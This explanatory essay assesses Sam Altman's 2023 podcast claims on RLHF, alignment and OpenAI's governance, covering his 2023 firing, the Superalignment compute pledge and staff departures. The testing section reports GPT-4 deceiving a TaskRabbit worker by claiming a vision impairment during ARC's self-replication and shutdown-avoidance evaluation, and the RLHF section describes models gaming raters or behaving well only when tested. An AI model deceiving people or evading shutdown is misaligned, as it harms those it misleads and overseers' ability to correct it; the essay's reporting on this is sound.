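# Sam Altman's 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, and how its claims on safety and governance held up

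## What Altman said about GPT-4, alignment and the risks of AI

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, spoke with Lex Fridman, a computer scientist and podcast host, on 20 March 2023, six days after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. Fridman published the conversation on 25 March as episode 367 of his podcast. It runs 2 hours 28 minutes (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Sam Altman*, 2023). They talked mainly about how GPT-4 works and what could go wrong with its successors. Altman also explained who controls OpenAI and why it limits its investors' profits.

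Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money, and Microsoft became a major investor. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached a million users in as little as five days, according to *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT ‘breaks capitalism’* (Bove, 2023). By the time of the interview, Musk, who had left the board in 2018, was attacking OpenAI as a closed company under Microsoft's control. Altman denied this in another podcast that same week (Prakash, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’*).

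Glasp's *Sam Altman* (2023) records 6.2 million YouTube views for Fridman's episode. New Atlas' *Sam Altman asks*, written the day after publication, admired OpenAI's openness and speculated that Altman was considering an unrestricted release of GPT-4 to frighten the world into action. Altman's words give that theory little support. He said OpenAI had discussed giving researchers the raw model, and he asked Fridman whether the company should open-source GPT-4. Fridman said no, because he knew people at OpenAI and thought they were good. He was a friendly interviewer, and the sharper objections came later, in writing. In *What can we learn from Lex Fridman’s interview with Sam Altman?*, a LessWrong critic heard "a mix of humbleness and hubris".

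### What RLHF rewards

Much of what Altman said about safety depends on one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns from a huge body of text. The resulting base model can pass tests and holds a lot of knowledge, but Altman called it hard to use. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he describes the simplest version of the RLHF step that follows, in which people choose the better of two outputs and reinforcement learning feeds their choice back into the model.

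The standard method has a step in between, which he skipped. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give every answer a score, r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If answer a scores 1.2 and answer b scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer a about 73% of the time. If the rater picks a, training widens the gap a little. If the rater picks b, training narrows the gap, and the adjustment is nearly three times as large because the prediction was further off. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%.

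In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that limits how far training moves the model from its starting point.

Altman said of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that "maybe it's not even mostly an alignment capability", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. He thought it mostly makes a model more usable. This fits how RLHF works, since the raters' choices add little new knowledge about subjects such as chemistry or law. They shift the model toward those of its possible answers that people find helpful, which is why Altman could say that the process needs much less data than the original training.

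His other claim was that alignment and capability are hard to separate, with a boundary "much fuzzier than people think". This follows too. A clear, correct answer is rated above a muddled one, and a polite refusal to help with a murder is rated above a set of instructions. Both comparisons enter the same formula, with no label marking the first as capability work and the second as safety work. The LessWrong critic accepted this but suspected Altman was also implying that nobody should blame OpenAI for racing ahead on capability, because alignment requires it. That would not follow, since a method can improve both without every advance in capability improving alignment. Altman himself allowed that the two diverge in important cases.

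Those cases involve what the score leaves out. RLHF rewards the answers that raters would choose. Truth counts only as far as raters can recognize it, so a confident error they miss can score higher than an honest "I don't know". The score also doesn't measure motives. A system that behaved well because it shared its makers' aims would score the same as one that behaved well because it was being tested. And once a system's work is too difficult for raters to judge, their preferences are weak evidence of its quality.

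Even at GPT-4's level the method left gaps. Fridman read out an example from the system card, OpenAI's document on the model's risks. The prompt asked for a statement of hatred toward Jews that Twitter would not take down. An early version of GPT-4 suggested euphemisms. The released version, after all the safety training, still produced a sentence expressing dislike of people who follow Judaism. (Fridman wasn't sure this counted as a bad output. It is hard to see why not.)

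Altman was most worried about bias from the human raters whose preferences shape the model, and he said that choosing them was the part OpenAI understood least. He said there is "a hidden asterisk" when people talk about aligning AI to human values, because they mean the values they approve of. Ideally, he said, something like a worldwide constitutional convention would set broad limits, and countries and individual users could adjust the system within them. He admitted that this was impractical as stated.

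Altman also said he wanted OpenAI's "degree of alignment" to rise faster than its rate of capability progress, and he thought GPT-4 had made reasonable progress there. The LessWrong critic asked what a degree of alignment is and how anyone could compare it with a rate of progress. The complaint is fair, because a reward model's score measures predicted approval on a scale with no fixed zero, and Altman offered no other unit.

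### The systems that come after

When Fridman asked how to solve the alignment problem, Altman replied that he did not think "we have yet discovered a way to align a super powerful system". He said only that RLHF worked at the current scale. OpenAI made the same point in a July 2023 recruiting appeal, calling the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved but tractable technical problem.

Altman sounded more optimistic in November 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that aligning a system to behave in a particular way had "worked surprisingly well", and reported his view that keeping AI from harming humanity would be easier than it might seem. The first claim is consistent with the interview, where he said that RLHF worked on existing models. But the second relies on inferring from success with today's systems that much stronger ones will be safe, which his 2023 caveat had ruled out.

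Fridman then asked Altman to make the best case for the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Altman said there was "some chance" of that, and that people who refuse to treat the danger as real will not put enough effort into preventing it. He pointed listeners to a blog post by Yudkowsky rather than making the case himself, and said he found the post well reasoned but disagreed with a lot of it. He didn't name the post, but it was probably *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which fits his description.

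Altman's own answer was to iterate by releasing systems early, learning from their faults, and limiting situations in which people have only one chance to get it right. He said that much of the founding work on AI safety predated the success of deep learning and had not been updated enough. He thought many predictions about AI had turned out wrong, including predictions about which safety problems would be hard.

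*AGI Ruin*, however, largely argues against iteration. Yudkowsky holds that a method for aligning a truly dangerous system must work the first time it matters, since failure would leave nobody to try again, and that methods which work on weak systems may break on strong ones. Having fewer one-shot situations is not enough if a single one is fatal, and the LessWrong critic likewise said that the number has to go down to zero.

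The disagreement is about whether people can learn about strong systems from the failures of weak ones. Where they can, Altman's approach of learning from released models is sensible, and theory written in advance is a poor substitute. But some faults might appear only once a system is capable enough to hide them or resist correction, and releasing GPT-4 could not reveal those. Altman's admission that he did not expect RLHF to be enough for powerful models counts somewhat against his approach, because RLHF was the main thing OpenAI had learned from its existing ones.

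#### Short timelines, slow takeoff

Iteration also needs time, so the speed of progress matters a lot to Altman's argument. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Altman asked Fridman which of four combinations would be safest, with AGI arriving soon or late and takeoff being slow or fast, and both men chose an early start.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
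|---|---|---|
| **AGI soon** | "The most likely good world", and the one OpenAI plans for | Altman is "very afraid" of it |
| **AGI later** | Harder to bring about, he thinks | Altman is "very afraid" of it |

Altman favored a takeoff that starts soon and proceeds slowly. He used loose numbers, with a takeoff beginning next year or in twenty years and lasting one year or ten. The slow part is easier to defend, since it gives people time to notice mistakes. Altman gave no reason on the podcast for wanting it to start soon, but OpenAI had given one a month earlier in an essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. OpenAI argued that if AGI arrives late, the first one could leap ahead by immediately using the far greater computing power built up by then, whereas an early AGI would have less spare hardware to exploit.

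The LessWrong critic saw no reason why the two axes should be linked, and thought the argument served to justify OpenAI's haste. The critic asked why Altman, if he wanted to give the world time to adapt, had not waited two or three years between ChatGPT and GPT-4. The hardware argument does link the axes, at least in theory, but it depends on computing power staying scarce in the meantime. OpenAI went on to do a great deal to make it plentiful, which reduces the safety margin that reaching AGI early was supposed to provide. In a later conversation with Altman, which StationLM transcribed, the investor Ben Horowitz described the company as building the biggest data center in history.

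#### Nearer dangers

When Fridman asked how AGI might go wrong, Altman described dangers that don't require superintelligence. He expected disinformation or economic shocks "at a level far beyond anything we're prepared for". He also said that if language models were already steering most of the discussion on Twitter, "we wouldn't" know. He was certain that capable open-source models with few or no safety controls would soon be common, and he wanted people to start trying remedies quickly, including regulation and using stronger AI to detect abuse. Customer service was the only large category in which he could see far fewer jobs relatively soon, and he wasn't sure about that.

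Altman's example of how fast such shocks can happen was the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, ten days before the recording. Depositors alarmed by Twitter had emptied their accounts through mobile apps faster than anything he remembered from 2008, and he thought people in power had not grasped how much had changed. He used the episode to argue for releasing AI systems early, while they are weak, so that institutions have time to adjust. This is a decent argument for early release, but it is much less useful for deciding how quickly each model should follow the last.

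He also worried about competition. Nobody wants to destroy the world, he said, but there is "the Moloch problem" (New Atlas's wording; The Singju Post's transcript has "the mollusk problem", surely an error). Moloch is a common nickname for a contest that drives every participant toward a result none of them wants. Altman expected people's "better angels" to win, and said that OpenAI did not have to out-compete everyone, since the world would contain many AGIs. Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 he was describing an intense race in which someone else would get there if OpenAI did not move quickly.

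### His technical expectations

Altman was rightly modest about GPT-4. He called it slow, buggy and "definitely not an AGI". A year later, back on Fridman's podcast, he said it "kind of sucks", a remark Morris (2024) discussed in *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*.

Altman said that a system would not count as superintelligence unless it could add significantly to scientific knowledge by discovering new fundamental science. He thought that doing this well would require important extensions to the GPT approach, and that developers still lacked the ideas for them. He also suspected that training used too much of a model's processing power to make it a database and too little to make it a "reasoning engine".

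That last remark has held up well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from checking the answer instead of from a rater's approval. Later results were far beyond GPT-4's abilities. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported.

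AI has passed Altman's test in mathematics, but he described it as something a superintelligence must be able to do, so passing it does not make these systems superintelligent. It is harder to say whether he was right about the missing ideas. Reasoning models keep the GPT design but change how developers train and run it, which could be called an important extension or a fairly small one. Altman expected a big new idea, but said he could also believe that some "GPT-10" would become a true AGI with only very small ones. In the conversation that StationLM transcribed, he recalled his earlier view of scaling laws, the regularities that let OpenAI predict a large model's performance from small training runs. He had thought the company would probably never "get that lucky again".

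## Whether OpenAI's board could hold Altman to account

In the March 2023 interview, Altman said that OpenAI's nonprofit was "still fully in charge". It had voting control of the business that took investors' money. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says this allowed it to do unusual things, such as cancel equity or merge with another organization. Fridman later asked whether he worried that the power of building AGI might corrupt him. Altman replied, "For sure." He thought it would be really bad for any one person to control the technology, and said he neither had nor wanted super-voting power or control of the board.

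Altman made his better-known remark on the subject, "The board can fire me. I think that's important", at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco on 22 June 2023, not in this interview. He had been asked whether the world should trust him, and his answer began "You shouldn't", as Sullivan (2023) recorded in *Sam Altman: You should not trust Sam Altman*.

Less than five months later the board did fire him, and within five days he was set to return. To hold a chief executive to account, a board needs the legal right to dismiss him, enough accurate information to know when it should, and a way to make the decision last. OpenAI's directors had the legal right, but their information was patchy and they could not make the decision last.

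### The right to dismiss him

Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of the directors could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. By the fall of 2023 there were six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Removing Altman took four votes, so if Brockman sided with him, all the others had to agree, including Sutskever, who worked for Altman.

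They did agree, and on 17 November 2023 they removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) said that after a "deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". No investor could stop them. Microsoft had pledged $13 billion, yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision only a minute before the public did, according to Fortune (2023).

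Altman told the truth on the narrow legal point that OpenAI's board could fire him. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for OpenAI's next board, found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", as OpenAI announced in March 2024. Altman doesn't dispute it. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'* (Pringle, 2024) reports his reply when an interviewer at Davos in January 2024 brought up his earlier assurances that the board could fire him. "The board did that," he answered, and he said it "did have all of the power there".

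The nonprofit's power to merge OpenAI with another organization is more doubtful. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on private memos and notes by senior OpenAI staff. (Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarizes it.) Some of the notes are by Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team before leaving to co-found its rival Anthropic. According to them, as Microsoft's first investment was closing in 2019, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone, and Altman denied that it existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this. If the provision still applied in 2023, the nonprofit could not have merged OpenAI on its own authority, and Altman overstated its power to Fridman.

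### What the directors knew

Toner said on The TED AI Show, a podcast, in May 2024 that Altman had made the board's job difficult for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). Some of her examples carry more weight than others.

One is the release of ChatGPT, which she said the directors learned about on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, supported this in court in May 2026. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she described "extreme concern" on the board about a release without any communication. Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, works for one of his companies and is the mother of four of his children. In Altman's defense, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research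 preview and few people expected it to matter much. He told Fridman that its importance lay in how easy it was to use, not in the underlying model. He may sincerely have thought it too minor for the board. But directors charged with overseeing the development of AGI would reasonably expect to hear about a public release in advance.

Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a fund for young AI companies that Entrepreneur put at $175 million. According to the transcript in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, he never told the board, although he kept presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Toner did not say when the board found out. After the ownership became public in early 2024, OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name as a quick and temporary way of setting it up.

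Whether Altman owned equity mattered because OpenAI promised that most of its directors were independent. Robison (2023) wrote in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* that Altman had originally taken no stake to preserve that majority. By the fall of 2023, only three of the six directors came from outside the company, one short of a majority, so OpenAI could keep its promise only by counting Altman as independent.

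The most serious example concerns GPT-4. Farrow and Marantz reported that at a meeting in December 2022 Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved various features of the coming model. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let users fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and one that deployed it as a personal assistant. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned the breach during many hours of briefing the board.

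All this happened three months before Altman's interview with Fridman. On the podcast, he described GPT-4's safety work as months of internal tests and outside red-teaming, in which people try to make a model behave badly before its release. That description may be accurate, but it leaves out that the nonprofit "in charge" had recently caught him giving it a wrong account of the approvals.

#### The memos

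The directors also had sources inside the company. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who resigned in May 2024, wrote to board members after GPT-4's release to complain about OpenAI's priorities. In the fall of 2023, Sutskever sent Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo about seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary. He had photographed some of the material with a phone, apparently to keep the images off company devices, and he set the final memos to disappear after they were read.

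One episode in the memos concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Altman apparently told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that it didn't need safety approval, and cited the company's general counsel, Jason Kwon. Murati asked Kwon, who replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". OpenAI told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "not a big deal". In the memos, Farrow and Marantz found a long series of alleged deceptions, many of which a reader might dismiss individually, but no single piece of conclusive evidence.

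Several of these people testified under oath in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the company's charitable purpose. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and gave no single cause for the dismissal. Sutskever confirmed that he had written of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, set executives against one another and was at times deceptive. She described a concern about management chaos rather than a dangerous product, and had wanted him to stay as chief executive.

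Altman told the jury that there had been misunderstandings and that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). This could be true of some episodes and false of others, and outsiders cannot know his intentions. But his intentions matter less for oversight than they did for the jury, because a board that gets a wrong answer about safety approvals is equally uninformed whether the chief executive lied or misremembered. Toner found the error only because she asked for documents, and she could not ask for documents about things she had never heard of.

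### Five days in November

| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman and makes Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigns. |
| Saturday 18 November | Two directors phone Altman to discuss his return, by his account. |
| Sunday 19 November | Talks fail. The board appoints Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offers to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI team. |
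| Monday 20 November | 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees sign a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigns. |
| Tuesday 21 November | The directors agree to bring Altman back under a new board. |

The board also approached Anthropic about a deal that could have combined the two companies, similar to the merger Altman had mentioned to Fridman, but Amodei refused.

Sutskever signed the staff letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman, and Murati signed it too. Both later testified that they had feared for OpenAI's survival. The board had told the staff almost nothing beyond its statement that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and Murati had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

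At Davos, Altman treated the letter as proof of devotion to the mission, because resigning would have "torched everyone's equity". But an employee who cared only about money also had good reason to sign. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Thrive Capital, the investor leading it, put the deal on hold within hours of the dismissal and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. Microsoft offered to match the pay of anyone who followed him. Colleagues also called some employees who hesitated and pleaded with them to sign. The loyalty may have been real, but 97% support under those conditions is weak evidence of what the staff thought about the board's complaint.

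OpenAI's directors had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, and even its survival, so in principle they could have let everyone leave. But Microsoft's offer also meant that the researchers could have continued their work there, where the nonprofit had no vote. The board controlled the company's shares and its name, but most of what made OpenAI powerful was the knowledge of employees who could leave. Toner thought the board had to either undo the dismissal or watch the company fall apart.

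Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, and said Microsoft was trying to stabilize OpenAI while preparing to hire its staff if necessary. Even if his account is accurate, those preparations strengthened Altman's bargaining position.

Altman made the departure of the old directors a condition of his return. Fortune (2023) reported that D'Angelo was the only one to keep a seat. Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman told Fridman a year after their first interview that the old board had suggested Summers, so Altman did not simply choose his own overseers. Altman and Brockman also stayed off the board at first. But during the talks Altman texted Nadella a proposal for the same three directors, with himself as chief executive and Taylor handling the investigation.

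### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors had set that investigation as a condition. Taylor and Summers chose WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm held dozens of interviews, read more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024, when OpenAI published a summary and Altman rejoined the board.

The summary does not vindicate either side. WilmerHale found that the November announcement accurately gave the directors' reasons, and that they acted because they had lost trust in Altman. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether removal was a reasonable choice. It faulted the directors for acting hurriedly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, which is hard to reconcile with their claim of a deliberative process. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) quotes Taylor as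 telling reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability.

WilmerHale also concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not driven the board's decision to remove Altman. This appears to contradict Toner, who had listed false information about safety processes among her reasons. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a director could think GPT-4 safe enough to release and still distrust an executive who misreported its approvals. Sutskever's testimony is harder to reconcile with WilmerHale's conclusion, because he said that Altman's behavior was bad for developing AI safely.

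It is unclear how far the review can be relied on. Farrow and Marantz reported that WilmerHale wrote no report and briefed Taylor and Summers orally. People close to the inquiry told them that the review had looked mainly for clear criminality, and one employee thought its aim was to acquit Altman. Taylor called the review "thorough and independent", and some of the lawyers also defended it. Without a written report, outsiders can't check whether the firm examined the December 2022 meeting or what it concluded.

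### What Altman said afterwards

When Altman returned to Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he called the old directors well-meaning on the whole, but said that a nonprofit's board doesn't "really answer to anyone but themselves" unless someone adds other rules (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). He would have liked OpenAI's board to answer to the world as a whole, as far as that was practical.

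Near the end, Fridman asked Altman whether he trusted himself with the power that would come from building AGI first. Altman started to repeat that no one person should have total control, then conceded that although the board had been legally able to fire him, "in practice, it didn't quite work". He called this "its own kind of governance failure". He said he could defend his actions, including fighting the dismissal after first accepting it, but that it was now harder to look Fridman in the eye and say that the board could just fire him. Two months earlier, at Davos, he had said that the board had all the power. The later answer is better, and he was candid to volunteer it.

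On 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, played the passage to the jury while disputing OpenAI's claim that the nonprofit controls the business. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's own lawyer questioned him, Altman replied that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board. That describes the paperwork correctly but leaves out that the directors signed it while nearly the whole staff was threatening to leave.

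Critics think the episode plainly refuted what Altman said in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *OpenAI #13* that Altman had said for years that it was important the board could fire him, then rebelled when it did. Altman's allies blame the directors instead, and they have a good case. The board surprised its largest partner, gave its staff no examples to support its complaint, and was discussing his return within a day. The strongest evidence is that the board lost Murati's support, even though she had given Sutskever material for his memos and so knew the complaint had substance. A single page about the safety approvals and the startup fund might have kept some of the others on the board's side.

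Even a better-run dismissal would have faced the same share sale and very probably the same offer from Microsoft. The mishandling also resulted partly from weak oversight. The directors relied on Altman for their facts and feared his reaction, so they gathered their evidence in secret, which made it very difficult to hold the full inquiry that WilmerHale wanted.

Altman's 2023 account of the nonprofit's legal powers was therefore mostly accurate, but he was mostly wrong to draw reassurance from it. Listeners would have taken "fully in charge" to mean that the nonprofit could replace its chief executive and still have a company to run. He may well have believed that too, since nobody had tried to replace him as of March 2023.

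## Whether safety kept the priority Altman described

After the old board's defeat, nobody outside OpenAI's management could easily force the company to put safety first, so a lot depended on what Altman wanted. On the podcast, he had made four claims about this (transcribed by The Singju Post), all of which can be checked against the later record.

| What Altman said in March 2023 | What would bear it out |
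|---|---|
| OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months before releasing it | Dates, outside testers, and changes to the model because of what they found |
| He wanted alignment to increase "faster than our rate of capability progress" | A measure of each, applied to one model after another |
| Rivals would "take shortcuts we're not going to take" | OpenAI keeping to its own rules when that costs it time or customers |
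| "We want to make our mistakes while the stakes are low" | Faults that come to light before they can hurt many people, and more caution as models get stronger |

Altman gave no measure of alignment, so the closest substitutes are the resources OpenAI devoted to alignment research and the behavior of its later models.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education, to look for dangerous behavior. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged that this had probably influenced what they looked for.

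The testing led to changes. RLHF had left the model brittle in some cases and overcautious in others, partly because the instructions to raters were too vague. OpenAI therefore added a second source of reward. A copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify answers, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive one or forbidden content. Training then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. OpenAI also used its models to rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that looked almost the same, so that the model would learn to tell them apart.

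By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. On a standard set of prompts, toxic output fell from 6.48% to 0.73%. But users could still get around the safeguards, and OpenAI wrote that its measures "remain brittle in some cases".

The testing was least complete on the more speculative dangers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. In one task, the model got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. ARC found the model ineffective at replicating on its own. However, ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that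 a reliable judgment would require both fine-tuning and testing the final version, but it released GPT-4 without such a judgment.

OpenAI also recruited forecasters to predict whether the launch would speed up the race between AI companies. They thought waiting another six months or publicizing the launch more quietly would reduce the effect. OpenAI didn't wait, although it gave the danger of a race as one reason for the six months it had already spent before launching.

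OpenAI did test GPT-4 for months, as Altman said, and it was unusually open about what remained unsettled after the tests. The system card did not cover custom fine-tuning, one of the two features whose approval Altman and the board had disagreed about.

### A fifth of the computing power

Altman told Fridman that it was a good time to "significantly ramp up technical alignment work" and that OpenAI was trying to work out how. In late 2022 he had written to a Berkeley graduate student that he might commit a billion dollars to the problem, perhaps as a prize. By spring 2023 he had stopped talking about a prize and wanted a team inside OpenAI.

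OpenAI announced that team in July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. Led by Sutskever and Leike, the team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years.

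This promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not a fifth of everything it would buy later. If OpenAI had 100 units then, it was promising 20. If its total doubled every year, those 20 units would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four. The timing was also vague. A source told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little until the end.

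Even so, the half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn agreed that the team never got close to the promised amount. OpenAI sets computing budgets quarterly, and its leadership routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later put its share at one to two percent of the company's computing power. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike has since called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool".

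The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after Altman's firing in November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. The second account is worse for Altman because it would mean OpenAI never really began to keep the promise, whereas the first could be partly a result of the fight over his job.

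In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines smarter than themselves. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. That August, Altman posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV (2024) reported, and OpenAI told a group of senators that this had always been the intention. The original announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and had described that work as additional to making current models safe. Counting ordinary safety work on ChatGPT toward the 20% would make the promise much easier to keep. OpenAI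 had until July 2027 to deliver, but it had already dissolved the team at the center of the plan.

### The people who left

Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", according to Fortune (2024). His complaint went back at least to the months after GPT-4's release, when he told board members that OpenAI put product and revenue first and AI capabilities second, "with alignment and safety coming third". Leike saw his team's budget and the refusals first-hand. Most heads of research want more computing power than they get, but OpenAI had publicly promised computing power to Leike's team.

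Daniel Kokotajlo, who had researched AI forecasting and governance, said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He was judging people he had worked under, but he was less well placed than Leike to see how they divided the computing power. William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, supported Leike on resources. He told the Senate in written testimony that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get what they needed (Saunders, 2024). He added that the incentive to rush applied to the whole industry.

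Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. He wrote in an essay, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't ready either. His opinion deserves weight because assessing this had been his job. But he did not expect OpenAI's leadership to find the statement controversial, and he left largely because he wanted to work and publish independently. OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team when he left.

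Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had belonged to that team, to testify on 7 May 2026. She had joined OpenAI in 2021, when people there commonly discussed AGI and safety. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying, "Over time it became more like a product-focused organization." The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes her as saying that without work like her team's "it would be difficult to achieve the mission". It also reports that she dated the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, but Fortune had reported it in May 2024. Campbell could describe how the culture changed over three years, though probably not why management made particular decisions. Under cross-examination, she accepted that OpenAI had likely needed significant funding. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit later that month (Tabios, 2026), but the verdict doesn't settle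 whether she was right about the culture.

John Schulman, a co-founder who took over the alignment work after Leike, gave a different account when he moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He said that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that "company leaders have been very committed to investing in this area". He had also seen the budgets, but only for the three months after Leike's public criticism, when OpenAI had strong reason to fund the work generously.

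Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that safety work had to rise "to match the stakes of each new model". They favored rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building over theoretical work on future ones, as Altman had on the podcast. People can reasonably disagree about that, but that preference did not explain why OpenAI had withheld computing power it had promised the Superalignment team.

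#### What it cost to speak

Former employees had a strong reason to keep quiet. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became theirs to keep, over time. When they left, they had to sign an agreement not to criticize the company or even acknowledge that this clause existed. OpenAI could take back the vested equity of anyone who broke the agreement, and it told employees they would lose it if they refused to sign. Kokotajlo refused, though the equity made up most of his family's wealth.

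The news site Vox revealed these terms in May 2024. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was already correcting the paperwork. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Altman had signed them on 10 April 2023, three weeks after his interview with Fridman. He may have been telling the truth, since chief executives do sign long documents without reading every clause, but he was responsible for the terms either way.

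OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements and told them it would not cancel their vested equity. When senators asked whether it would give up other ways of penalizing critics, such as excluding them from private share sales, it only repeated that it would not cancel the equity. Shareholders in a private company can rarely sell outside these sales, so the threat of exclusion could discourage critics almost as much as the threat of cancellation.

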